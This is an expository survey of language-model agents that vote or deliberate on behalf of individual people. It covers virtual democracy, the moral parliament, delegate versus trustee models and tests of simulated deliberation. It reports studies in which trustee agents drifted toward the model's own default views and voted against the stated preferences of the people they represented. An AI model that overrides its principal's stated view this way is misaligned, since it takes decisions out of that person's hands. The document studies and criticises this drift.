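# Language-model agents as delegates for individual people

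## What a simulated delegate is and where the idea came from

A simulated delegate is a software agent that speaks, writes, votes or bargains on behalf of one identified person. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Someone gives the agent information about the person, such as survey answers or an interview, and the agent takes part in a collective decision in that person's place. A simulated parliament is a group of these agents whose votes, drafts or debate produce a common result. The idea draws on machine learning, the mathematical study of voting, and political theory, where writers have long disagreed about what it means for one party to act in the name of another.

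*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that works this way. A new user talks with an agent, which asks about the user's views and keeps notes in a free-text file that serves as its memory. The user also sets how often the agent should look for new discussions. At those times, whether or not the user is present, the agent goes through the open discussions and joins those for which it rates its notes as sufficient. It writes a short opinion on the user's behalf, may add a proposal for the whole group, and ranks all the proposals from best to worst. A voting rule then combines all the agents' rankings to select one winning statement. The user may not have heard of the discussion, but can look up afterwards what the agent did and change it.

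### How a model comes to stand for one person

A language model without further instructions does not represent any particular person. Developers have several ways to make it represent someone, and they often combine them.

The simplest method is to put the person's own words into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) collected free-text answers about abortion policy from 100 US residents. A model then used each person's answers to predict how well statements the person had not seen would match their view. The model itself does not change, so it can stand for a different person as soon as it is given that person's answers.

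Stored memory lets a delegate use what it learns about a person in later discussions. Survey answers on abortion help little when the next question is about housing, so Habermolt's agents each keep one file across discussions and write every new opinion from it. However, the agent chooses what to record after an interview, and any view it leaves out cannot inform later votes.

Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself through additional training on examples of the desired behaviour. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) did this with two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022. Their data came from small groups in the United Kingdom. Each participant wrote an opinion on a political question, read a draft statement meant to express the group's common ground, and wrote a critique of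 the draft. The researchers gave the model the question, one person's opinion and the draft, and trained it to raise the probability of the critique that person had written. In one case, a participant supported some form of wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. Writing in this participant's place, the smaller fine-tuned model only agreed with the draft, while the larger one agreed and added that the tax should not be so severe as to make people leave.

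Jarrett and colleagues trained the model on data from 1,828 participants and tested it on 462 others. The model therefore learned how people in general get from an opinion to a critique, while the information about each individual still came from the prompt. One could also train a separate model for each person, but few people have written enough on public questions to make that practical.

### Mediators, synthetic samples and elected representatives

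A mediator is a model that helps people who are present reach agreement, without representing any of them. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which drafts a group statement from what the participants write and revises it after their criticism. Such a system can process hundreds of opinions, but Low and colleagues point out that participants must still read, write and return as the discussion continues. A simulated delegate does that work for them, but they lose the chance to object immediately, which they would keep with a mediator.

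A synthetic survey sample represents a population. Researchers prompt a model with many demographic profiles, collect the answers, and compare the totals with those of a real survey. The simulated respondents don't each have to resemble a real person for the totals to be accurate, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A delegate, however, acts for one person, who is misrepresented when it votes the wrong way even if other delegates' errors balance the total. Jarrett and colleagues draw on earlier studies in which models prompted with social and demographic traits captured the general sentiment of a group but were less reliable at finer levels of detail. Good results for synthetic samples are therefore weak evidence that delegates can represent individuals accurately.

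A digital twin, a model given data about one person in order to predict that person's answers, is closer to a delegate. The two can use the same technology, but a researcher reads a twin's output as a forecast, while a delegate's output serves as the person's contribution to a decision. Jarrett and colleagues trained their models so that designers could try out decision procedures in simulation, and did not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability. Low and colleagues moved from simulation to delegation the following year.

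A simulated delegate acts for one person and has no rival candidates, whereas an elected representative acts for thousands of people who disagree among themselves, who chose this candidate over others, and who can choose someone else next time. Politicians also bring their own convictions to the job. Low and colleagues hold that their agents have no perspectives of their own, and that whatever an agent writes only brings the user's perspective into the discussion. That describes the design, but whether a model adds opinions from its training in practice is an empirical question.

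### Some notions from social choice theory

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, provides terms for describing what a group of delegates does. The *alternatives* are the options a group chooses from. A referendum may have two. In the work of Fish and colleagues, the alternatives are all the well-formed statements anyone could make on a topic, and there may be infinitely many.

A *utility* is a number that represents how good an alternative is for a person, written u_i(a) for alternative a and person i. Fish and colleagues use it to measure how accurately and completely a statement captures the person's viewpoint. *Approval* is a utility that is 1 if the person accepts a statement and 0 if the person does not. A *ranking* orders the alternatives by utility but does not show how much better one is than another.

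A *voting rule* is a function that takes everyone's ballots and returns a winner or a collective ranking. Under the Borda rule, which will come up often, each voter ranks m alternatives and gives m − 1 points to the favourite, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0. If one voter ranks a over b over c, and another ranks b over c over a, then a gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, b gets 1 + 2 = 3, and c gets 0 + 1 = 1, so b wins. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, would leave a and b tied here. Other rules compare the alternatives in pairs, based on which one a majority prefers. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, note that many impossibility theorems rule out a perfect voting rule, and that the right choice often depends on the context.

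### Virtual democracy

All these rules need ballots, and people have limited time to fill them in. One remedy is to learn a model of each voter's preferences from example choices, then count the models' predictions as votes when a new decision comes up. Kahng and colleagues named this virtual democracy and call the models "virtual voters". Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues turned the idea into a working system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They credit Vincent Conitzer and colleagues with the suggestion that models of people's moral values might be used to cast votes.

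The researchers applied the method to dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it will kill one group of people or another. They used about 18.3 million choices made by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judged such dilemmas. They described each outcome by a list x of 23 features, such as the number of victims, their ages, and whether they were crossing legally. For each voter i, they estimated a list of weights β_i, one per feature. The typical utility of outcome x for that voter is the weighted sum β_i · x, and random noise around it allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is then Φ(β_i · (x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best estimate of β_i makes the voter's recorded choices most probable.

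A car has a fraction of a second to act and cannot poll a million models. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore averaged all the weight lists into one, and the car picks the outcome with the highest utility under that average. They proved that when this single model represents the whole electorate, every voting rule that meets a few mild conditions accepts the same winner. To test how often averaging changed the winner, they compared the result with a Borda vote over rankings sampled from the individual models. The winners matched in 98.2 per cent of test cases with two alternatives and 95.1 per cent with ten.

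Those figures measure agreement between two ways of combining models. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the test cases. The individual models may also be inaccurate, since the average visitor had made about 14 choices. In a separate test on artificial voters, the method identified the correct winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4 per cent of the time with 100.

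Averaging also means that no model of any particular person takes part in the decision. A minority shifts the average a little and has no other influence, however many decisions follow. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used the same data, but with a separate model for each country, and applied voting rules to these models over 100 rounds.

A smaller virtual democracy project came closer to giving each person a delegate. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff matched donors with recipients by hand, with each dispatcher handling over 100 donations on a busy day, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with donors, recipients,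 volunteers and staff to design an algorithm for the matching. The hard question was how far a volunteer should have to drive so that food reaches a poorer neighbourhood.

Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program estimated weights from the answers, much as in the car study. Participants could also create a second model by scoring each feature themselves. They then looked at example decisions from both models and chose the one that better reflected their beliefs. For every donation, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, the Borda rule merges the rankings, and a human dispatcher sees the recommendations with an explanation. The project didn't need to average the individual models into one, because it had only a few dozen voters and no split-second deadline. Kahng and colleagues, who worked on the same project, put the models' accuracy at about 90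 per cent on individual comparisons.

Lee and colleagues found that participants were confident in their models. They also found that, on past data, the algorithm spread donations more evenly than the dispatchers had, without making drives longer. The study began with 23 participants, of whom 15 completed every session. The people who eat the food had no models, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them, partly because the charity had no contact details for them.

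Researchers usually group a kidney exchange project with this work, although it fits less well. In a kidney exchange, patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 people recruited online to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They computed a priority weight for each of eight patient types from the answers and used the weights only to break ties.

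Noothigattu and colleagues object that this scheme involves no voting, since people's answers go straight into one set of weights for society. They also question what the weights mean. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, it does not follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. This second objection may matter less in practice, because Freedman and colleagues found in simulations that the exact weights made little difference as long as they ranked the patients in the same order. The order strongly affected patients with hard-to-match blood types.

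### The moral parliament

The idea's other source is philosophy. Suppose a person finds several ethical theories plausible and cannot decide between them. They could multiply the value each theory assigns to an action by how probable they think the theory is, then add up the results. But this requires a common scale, and it is unclear how much happiness on a utilitarian's scale should equal one broken promise on a Kantian's.

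Nick Bostrom proposed a way around the difficulty in a 2009 blog post, "Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?", which drew on joint work with Toby Ord. He imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's confidence in it. Someone who is 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 40 per cent confident in a Kantian theory would seat 60 utilitarian delegates and 40 Kantian ones. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person should do what the parliament decides.

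Under plain majority rule, the 60 would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom proposed that the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, even though the option with the most votes in fact wins. A bloc of 40 can then bargain, supporting the majority on a question it cares little about in return for votes on one it cares about a great deal. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the proposal in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They based their preferred version on proportional chances voting, a rule under which an option with 40 per cent of the votes has a 40 per cent chance of winning.

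Separate representatives, bargaining across issues and protection for minorities all carry over when the delegates stand for people, but the justification for allocating seats does not. In Bostrom's parliament, the number of seats reflects how likely a theory is to be true, whereas citizens ordinarily have equal votes whether or not they are likely to be right. A moral parliament also advises only the person whose credences determined its seats, while a parliament of people's agents may decide matters for everybody.

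A person can read what their delegate said and object that it misstates their view. No one can do this for a delegate that represents utilitarianism, although philosophers may argue over what the theory implies. An agent's vote for a living person is a prediction, and it can be wrong. The models in virtual democracy could also be wrong, but in fewer ways because, as Fish and colleagues note, they predicted preferences over a fixed set of alternatives and did not generate new ones. A language model lets people state their views in their own words, and it can respond to proposals that nobody foresaw or write them itself. But how it gets from notes to an opinion is much harder to follow than a short list of weights, which a voter could inspect and dispute.

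People are also less settled than theories. They change their minds, and on many questions they have no view until someone asks. A person may also request one thing and be better off with another, so the agent's designer has to decide whether it should vote for what the person requests or for what would be better for them.

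## What the agent should represent

An agent could vote for what a person says they want now, for what would serve the person's interests, or for what the person would think after learning more and debating the question with others. All three lead to the same vote on many questions, but they can lead to different votes on others, such as a tax on fuel.

### One voter and a fuel tax

Suppose a woman in rural France drives to work and opposes a proposed carbon tax, which would raise the price of petrol. The government would return the revenue to every adult in equal shares. She would pay 180 euros a year in tax and receive 220, but she believes she would lose money. After a week's discussion with other citizens, she might accept the tax. An agent that follows her stated view votes against the tax, and one that serves her financial interest votes for it. An agent that represents the view she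 would hold after that discussion has to estimate how likely she is to change her mind, which she does not know herself.

In *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, Douenne and Fabre (2022) surveyed a representative sample of French voters after the Yellow Vests protests, which had begun as a revolt against carbon taxation. Douenne reports that such a tax would leave 70 per cent of households better off, but only 10 per cent would support it. A parliament of agents that repeated voters' stated views would therefore reject the tax, while one that voted according to its effect on each household's income would pass it, even if neither made any error in representing its members.

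Respondents also believed, wrongly, that the tax would weigh most on the poor, and they doubted that it would help the environment, so correcting the voter about her 40 euros might not change her vote. It might also be hard to correct her at all. In an earlier draft, *Can we reconcile French people with carbon tax* (2019), Douenne and Fabre showed their estimate to people who would gain but expected to lose, and only 12 per cent were convinced. Respondents gave more weight to new information when it suggested that they would lose. An agent that assumed the figures would persuade the voter to accept the tax would be wrong about most people like her. A week of discussion may persuade more people than a figure on a screen, but the survey did not test that.

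The voter's interests also go beyond her income. She may care about the climate her children will live in, or believe that a government should not tax people for driving to work where there is no bus. Anyone who builds an agent to serve people's interests has to answer the philosophical question of whether that second belief is one of her interests or merely one of her opinions.

### Delegates and trustees

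Political theorists have long argued over a similar choice for elected representatives. Under the delegate model, a representative does what the constituents say they want. Under the trustee model, the representative judges what would serve them and acts on that judgement, even against their wishes. Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of the trustee model in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, telling them that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He thought that a representative who sacrificed this judgement to the voters' opinion would betray them. James Madison's warning that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm" is a reason for caution.

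Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that neither model is enough by itself. Someone who only carries out instructions is more like a tool than a representative, and someone who persistently ignores people's wishes has stopped representing them. On her account, a representative acts in people's interest, which will not normally conflict with what they want. When it does, the representative owes them a good explanation. An agent following this account would have to show the voter why it expects her to gain before it voted against her stated view on the fuel tax, so that she could reconsider or overrule it.

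Andrew Rehfeld pointed out in 2009 that the contrast between delegates and trustees combines several questions. One is whether the representative pursues the good of the whole country or of some part of it. Another is whose judgement decides what that good requires. A third is how much the prospect of reward or dismissal influences the representative, which has no obvious counterpart in an agent without a career. The distinction between aims and judgement matters for design because people may want different combinations of the two. The voter may want her agent to support whatever is best for France but to rely on her judgement of what that is. Another person may want an agent that looks only after their own income but relies on its own estimates. Burke's trustee served the whole nation, whereas a simulated delegate built on the trustee model would usually serve one person.

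### An experiment with models as trustees

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in each role. They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models then voted on behalf of each person: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, and the smaller GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku. All four are much less capable than current models.

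The researchers chose five policies on which experts largely agree: restricting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, keeping tariffs low, fluoridating water, and requiring vaccination for public school. The ten contested policies included the minimum wage, abortion, immigration, universal healthcare, sentences for violent crime, and a state pension for everyone over 65. Each policy also appeared with its wording reversed, so a consistent voter would say yes to one version and no to the other. To record each model's default position, the researchers first asked it, without providing a biography, whether the policy would benefit society.

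For the delegate condition, the model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. For the trustee condition, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes or a no would be for the person, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. In one version the model gave each option six scores, one for each five-year period over the next 30 years. If u_t is the score for period t, with t running from 0 to 5, the option's total is the sum of δ^t · u_t. When δ is 1, every period counts equally; when δ is 0.5, the last period counts only one thirty-second as much as the first. In the other version the model gave each option one short-term and one long-term score, and the total was w · u_short + (1 − w) · u_long. The agent votes yes if yes has the higher total. (The paper writes α for both δ and w, although a high δ favours the distant future and a high w favours the present.)

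One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it gave a yes vote 55 points in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. If the short term has weight w, yes totals 70 − 15w and no totals 50 + 25w, so the trustee votes yes when w is below 0.5. Another Republican, Margaret, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a universal state pension because she believes in self-reliance, but its trustee scores favoured the pension at any value of w. Its explanation of those scores covered her finances and health but not her belief in self-reliance, whereas Claude's answer for Maria did list her political principles as a point for voting no. Whether a conviction counted as part of a person's welfare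 varied from one answer to the next.

On policies with an expert consensus, trustees that gave most weight to the long term generally moved towards the expert view. Average support for restricting carbon emissions across the four models rose from 75 per cent among delegates to nearly 100 per cent among trustees. On contested policies, trustees moved towards the model's own default, which tended to be liberal. Agreement with the default rose from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

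Switching from delegates to trustees would barely affect some voters but would reverse many of the votes cast for others. Delegates for Republicans agreed with the model's default on 19 per cent of contested votes, while trustees for the same people agreed with it on nearly 62 per cent. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. Agreement rose from 54 to 76 per cent among people with incomes under $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 per cent among those with incomes over $100,000.

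Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off in which trustees may make better-informed decisions where knowledge is settled but introduce bias where it is not. Their experiment supports the claim about bias more firmly than the claim about better decisions. The models' defaults almost always matched the expert view on the consensus policies, so a trustee that reverted to its default would also have moved towards the experts. Distinguishing good judgement from reversion would require policies on which the default is wrong. Expert agreement is also an imperfect measure of one person's interests. Economists favour low tariffs because of their effect on the whole economy, but a trustee is supposed to serve the person it represents, and a steelworker may be better off with high tariffs.

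Some of the scores were too inconsistent to count as judgement. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini backed higher tariffs in 97 per cent of votes and, when the proposal was worded the opposite way, backed keeping tariffs low in every vote. The researchers suspect that this model was too weak to give reliable scores. Their overall averages include both wordings, which cancels much of any tendency to say yes, but a real ballot has only one wording. The two larger models generally showed a bigger gap between delegate and trustee votes, so better models may not remove the drift towards the default.

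No real people took part, so it is unknown whether the delegates voted as such people would or whether the trustees served them. GPT-4o's imaginary Republicans and Democrats may also be more predictable than real ones, which would exaggerate the shift. Fulay and colleagues recommend that any system that departs from people's stated preferences tell them so, and they warn that widespread use of trustees could give model providers a great deal of power.

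### Predicting what people would conclude

A trustee replaces the voter's judgement with the model's. An agent could instead try to predict what the voter would conclude if she had time and good information. One source of this idea is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a very advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

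People already run a modest version of this exercise. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of the public, gives them balanced information and time to discuss it, and surveys them again. Stanford FSI's *America in One Room: Climate and Energy* (2021) presents one as a way to learn what Americans would think about climate policy after considering it in depth. According to Bürgerrat's *America in One Room*, support for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 rose from 53.7 to 65.6 per cent. A citizens' assembly is similar but usually ends with recommendations. Political scientists call both mini-publics.

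In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed simulating mini-publics with language models. AI systems face very many small questions about values, such as how a chatbot should answer somebody who asks about abortion. Leike (2023) estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can take weeks or months. He wanted a cheap approximation for questions that would never get a real mini-public, and held that people should always take part in important decisions.

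The work begins with a varied set of difficult questions whose answers depend on values. People from many backgrounds then deliberate on these questions while researchers record what they say and decide. AI assistants find information for the participants, write neutral briefings and help them understand one another, so that they can concentrate on value judgements. Each participant also writes a page or two about their upbringing, politics, moral beliefs and formative experiences. Leike preferred these accounts to a list of demographic traits because people with the same traits often disagree.

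Engineers next fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant's contributions, given that participant's background. Jarrett and colleagues later trained models in a similar way, but on single critiques of a draft instead of whole discussions. When a new question comes up, copies of Leike's model with different backgrounds debate it, and the system combines their conclusions. The copies might debate until they reach a compromise, or they might vote. Leike also considered quadratic voting, which lets a person cast extra votes on a question they care about, at a cost that rises with the square of the number of votes. Real voters could illicitly trade votes under this rule, but a designer can prevent simulated voters from doing so.

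Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer for objecting to it. Pressing the button would start a simulated mini-public to debate whether the answer was appropriate. The user could read the debate or join in, and human reviewers could examine cases where the mini-public disagreed with the chatbot.

The backgrounds don't have to belong to real people. Leike suggested that the system could include perspectives from groups too small to appear in any real assembly, and participants representing those groups would not be simulated delegates. But a person could write their own background and watch a debate run as if they had taken part. The participant based on that background would be their delegate.

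Leike acknowledged that models carry stereotypes from their training data, that most people will not understand the technology, and that nobody is clearly responsible for a bad decision. He also thought it technically hard to simulate people who change their minds. Another problem is deciding what counts as a person's considered view. A participant who knew more and reasoned better might decide more wisely, but education tends to change people's values as well as their knowledge. If the designer makes a simulated voter much better at economics, it becomes less clear that her conclusions about a fuel tax are still her own. The same is true if the designer makes her more willing to compromise, an option Leike discussed and said would make the simulation less faithful.

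### Simulated debates and a real one

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether current models can predict the outcome of a debate. They prompted six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude-Haiku-5.5, with extended reasoning switched off. They did not fine-tune the models on recorded deliberation, so the study does not test Leike's full proposal.

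In one set of experiments, groups of six agents with invented Korean biographies debated policy questions over three rounds. Each agent privately chose between two positions before the debate and after every round. The agents responded to one another and gave reasons for both sides, and between 35 and 50 per cent changed position. The researchers then had the same agents speak for three rounds without seeing one another's contributions. With five of the six models, the groups finished with almost the same division of opinion as after a debate, so most of the movement had not depended on hearing other agents' arguments.

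Groups also tended to end near the same position, whether they began unanimous for either side or evenly split. This resembles the drift towards a default that Fulay and colleagues found in trustees, although the researchers do not name a mechanism. A one-line reminder of an agent's starting position sharply reduced the movement. Conversation quality did not help to identify real persuasion either, since two other models rated debates in which nobody changed sides at least as highly, on most measures, as debates in which many did.

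Jang and colleagues then compared agents with a real deliberative poll, held in South Korea in 2017, on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They created 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in 83 groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

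| Stage | Real panel | Lowest and highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0 | 28.7 to 89.0 |
| After information | 59.3 | 34.0 to 63.3 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

The real panel recommended that construction resume, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping it. A forecast of no change in opinion from the first survey would have missed the final result by 2.2 percentage points, while the closest model missed it by about 10. The models correctly stated the real outcome when researchers asked them directly, but did not reproduce it in the simulation. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one made little difference.

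A further test suggests why the debates went wrong. The researchers showed each agent the same argument against its position and varied only the supposed source. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. When it was presented as the agent's own earlier statement, between 81 and 93 per cent switched. An agent that follows its own previous text so readily, and discounts what others say, represents a citizen poorly in a debate.

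These agents were given only five facts about each person, which leave out most of what shapes an opinion. The real participants also spent three days with experts and moderators, while the agents had short summaries and three rounds of discussion. Richer records or training on real deliberation might improve the results. The comparison also covers only totals, because the organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so even matching totals would not have shown that each agent matched the person it represented.

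Comparing agents' discussions with transcripts of real citizens' assemblies would show whether agents raise the same arguments as people and respond to them in the same way, but published results are hard to find. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* sets out such a project, with models based on patterns of reasoning from real assemblies. The nearest available results concern officials. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned models on transcripts of appeal court hearings, school boards and town councils, labelled with actions such as proposing a motion. This reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next words, by 67 per cent, and human judges often found it hard to tell simulated excerpts from real ones. Citizens' assemblies may be harder to simulate, because their members mostly meet for the first time and the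 purpose is to let them change their minds, whereas officials in regular meetings have roles and habits that a model can learn. A simulated debate can also be convincing without reaching the right conclusion, as the Korean debates illustrate.

### Checking a view that nobody has formed

The voter can check an agent's prediction of her present opinion of the fuel tax, but not its prediction of the opinion she would hold after a week's discussion, because the discussion has not taken place. If she rejects the second prediction, the agent's designer can always reply that she would have accepted it after the week. The designer's preferences or the model's defaults could then determine her vote, against her stated opinion, on the grounds that she would agree if she were better informed.

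Leike's answer was to hold real mini-publics on some of the questions and compare their conclusions with the simulation's. Of the three tests he discussed, he considered this one closest to what matters, and also the most expensive. Another was to ask the people who took part how well the model expresses their views. The third was to measure how well the model predicts participants' exact words, which he thought of little use because it rewards matching their phrasing over their values. He wanted the comparisons with real deliberations to continue for as long as the system was in use. They work best when the simulated participants have the backgrounds of real people, who can then deliberate themselves.

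This works like any sample audit. If the organisers choose questions at random from those the system has to answer, the share it gets wrong in the sample is an estimate of the share it gets wrong overall. Each check costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the organisers can run only a few, and the estimate is rough. If 20 real mini-publics all agreed with the simulation, the error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the checks would have cost several million dollars. The Shin-Kori comparison is a single check of this kind, on a question that nobody chose at random, but it showed that the prompted agents failed on that question, since all six models reached the wrong majority.

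A sample of questions supports conclusions only about similar questions. Leike acknowledged that a model may do badly on unfamiliar questions and rare opinions, and new policy questions are often unfamiliar. Two real mini-publics drawn from the same population may also reach different conclusions, so organisers would need to run some questions twice to learn how close a match they can reasonably expect. In a question-and-answer document from Stanford Woods Institute's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*, the organisers accepted that participants drift back to some degree towards their old opinions after the event. A designer therefore has to decide whether a voter's considered view is the one she holds on the last day of discussion or the one she holds six months later.

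For a delegate that represents one person, the check is even weaker. The voter can deliberate on the fuel tax for the first time only once, and she might have reached a different conclusion in another group. An agent can offer at most a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance that she would accept the tax. Researchers can test whether about 30 per cent of such predictions come true across many people and questions. If they do, the agents' probabilities are reliable on average, but that would not justify a vote for the tax in her name, because the agent estimates that she would probably still oppose it.

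Real deliberations cannot test a prediction of what people would think if they knew far more than anyone does, because no such people exist to take part. Leike avoided this problem by limiting his proposal to people's present values. When people change their minds, researchers would record new deliberations and retrain the model. He considered it a drawback that the system would then make moral progress no faster than humans do.

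## When an agent counts as a faithful stand-in

No model will reproduce a person word for word, so a designer who wants an agent to do what the person would do needs a standard for which differences matter. Fulay and colleagues note that researchers usually test an agent against people's own answers, such as survey responses. At a 2023 NeurIPS workshop, Jarrett and colleagues proposed judging the agent by the group's decision instead. Under this standard, called outcome equivalence, an agent is faithful if the group reaches a result equivalent to the one it would have reached with the person taking part.

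### The parts of a collective decision

The account applies to any procedure in which people, called *participants*, contribute over one or more rounds and the group reaches a result. The *state* is everything that has happened so far, such as the question and the opinions already given. A participant's *behaviour* is the probability of each thing they might write or do in each state, since the same person may word an objection differently on different days.

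The *mechanism* is the procedure that turns the current state and everyone's contributions into the next state. Counting votes is a mechanism, and so is a language model that turns a group's opinions into a draft. The *outcome* is the final state. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good the outcome is for one participant, given that participant's preferences.

### Three standards

Replacing a person with an agent changes one participant's behaviour but not the mechanism. Jarrett and colleagues compare three ways to define a replacement that makes no difference.

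The strictest standard for a faithful stand-in requires the agent to be exactly as likely as the person to write any given sentence in every situation. The second allows the agent's words to differ from the person's, provided that each step has the same expected value under every permitted way of scoring it. The third requires only the same expected payoffs at the end.

Meeting the first standard implies meeting the second, and meeting the second implies meeting the third under a technical condition on the scoring. If the designer permits every mechanism and every way of scoring a step, the second standard becomes as strict as the first, because some way of scoring will reward a particular choice of words. The third standard may still let an agent vary anything in its writing that never affects the payoffs.

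Jarrett and colleagues prefer the third standard because they consider copying words both too strong and too weak a test. It is too strong because much of what people write doesn't affect the result. The participant who warned against a severe wealth tax left the apostrophes out of "its" and "wont". An agent that made the same point with correct punctuation would fail the first standard, although the group's statement would presumably be the same.

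Copying is too weak a standard because a word-matching score treats each contribution separately, while errors can build up over several rounds. If an agent is slightly too agreeable about a first draft, the second draft moves away from the person's view, and all later comments respond to the wrong text. An agent could also match nearly all of a person's words but leave out "not". An exact copy would meet all three standards, but every real agent is an imperfect copy.

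The features of a person's writing that an agent needs to match depend on how the group makes its decision. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which agents representing invented people divided a budget among four priorities in AI safety, while another model drafted the group's budget. The researchers told some agents to write about five words per message and others up to 100. The more an agent wrote, the closer the final budget came to the one its person wanted. Whether the agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference. In this procedure, an agent much wordier than the person it represents could change the result even if it stated that person's position correctly.

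### Measuring the difference

Jarrett and colleagues turn the third standard into a measure, which they call representativity:

R(π*, π̃) = max L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] ), where the maximum is over all τ in T and all Q in 𝒬.

- π* is the real behaviour of everyone in the group, and π̃ is the group's behaviour after agents have replaced one or more members.
- τ is a mechanism, and T is the set of mechanisms that the designer has in mind.
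- ω is the outcome, Q(ω) is the list of its payoffs to the participants, and 𝒬 is the set of payoff functions that the designer has in mind.
- E is the expected value: the average over all the outcomes the process might produce, weighted by their probabilities.
- L measures how far apart the two lists of payoffs are, for example by their average absolute difference.

A low value is good, despite the name, and zero means perfect equivalence. Taking the maximum makes it a worst-case measure, so an agent's good performance under one mechanism does not offset bad performance under another.

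Suppose A, B and C vote on a new tax. The tax has a payoff of −1 for A and +1 for each of the others, and everyone gets 0 without it. B and C cast their own votes for the tax, but A sends an agent, which wrongly votes for it too. The table shows three voting rules, including proportional chances voting, under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

| Voting rule | If A votes | If A's agent votes | Average difference in payoff |
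|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Tax passes, 2 to 1 | Tax passes, 3 to 0 | 0 |
| Unanimity | Tax fails | Tax passes | 1 |
| Proportional chances | Tax passes with probability 2/3 | Tax passes for certain | 1/3 |

If T contains only majority rule, R is 0 and the agent counts as perfectly faithful. Adding unanimity to T raises R to 1, even though the agent and its mistake are the same. Calling an agent faithful therefore means little unless one also specifies the set of mechanisms. An agent that passed its tests in majority votes could do serious harm on a committee where each member has a veto.

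### Errors that leave the result unchanged

A's agent goes undetected under majority rule because A's vote was not decisive. In a national referendum almost nobody's vote is decisive, so an agent for one citizen could vote at random and still pass. Majority rule can also hide large errors across a whole panel. One simulation of the Korean nuclear panel by Jang and colleagues overstated support for resuming construction by 32 percentage points before anyone received information, yet a majority vote at that point would have produced the real panel's decision.

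Agents that each pass when tested alone can also fail together. If 60 of 101 voters support the tax and one supporter's agent wrongly votes no, the tax still passes by 59 to 42, so any supporter's agent that makes this mistake would pass when tested alone. If ten of them make it at once, the tax fails by 50 to 51.

Testing everyone together can hide errors too. Suppose A would vote no and B would vote yes, but their agents each vote the opposite way. The count is still two to one in favour, so any rule that ignores who cast which ballot, including unanimity and proportional chances, gives the same result as before. A designer could catch such errors by replacing one person at a time under proportional chances voting, where every vote changes the odds. But for a simple yes-or-no vote, it would be easier to compare the agent's ballot with the person's. Outcome equivalence is more useful for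 written contributions, where two texts may differ in many ways and it is hard to tell which differences matter.

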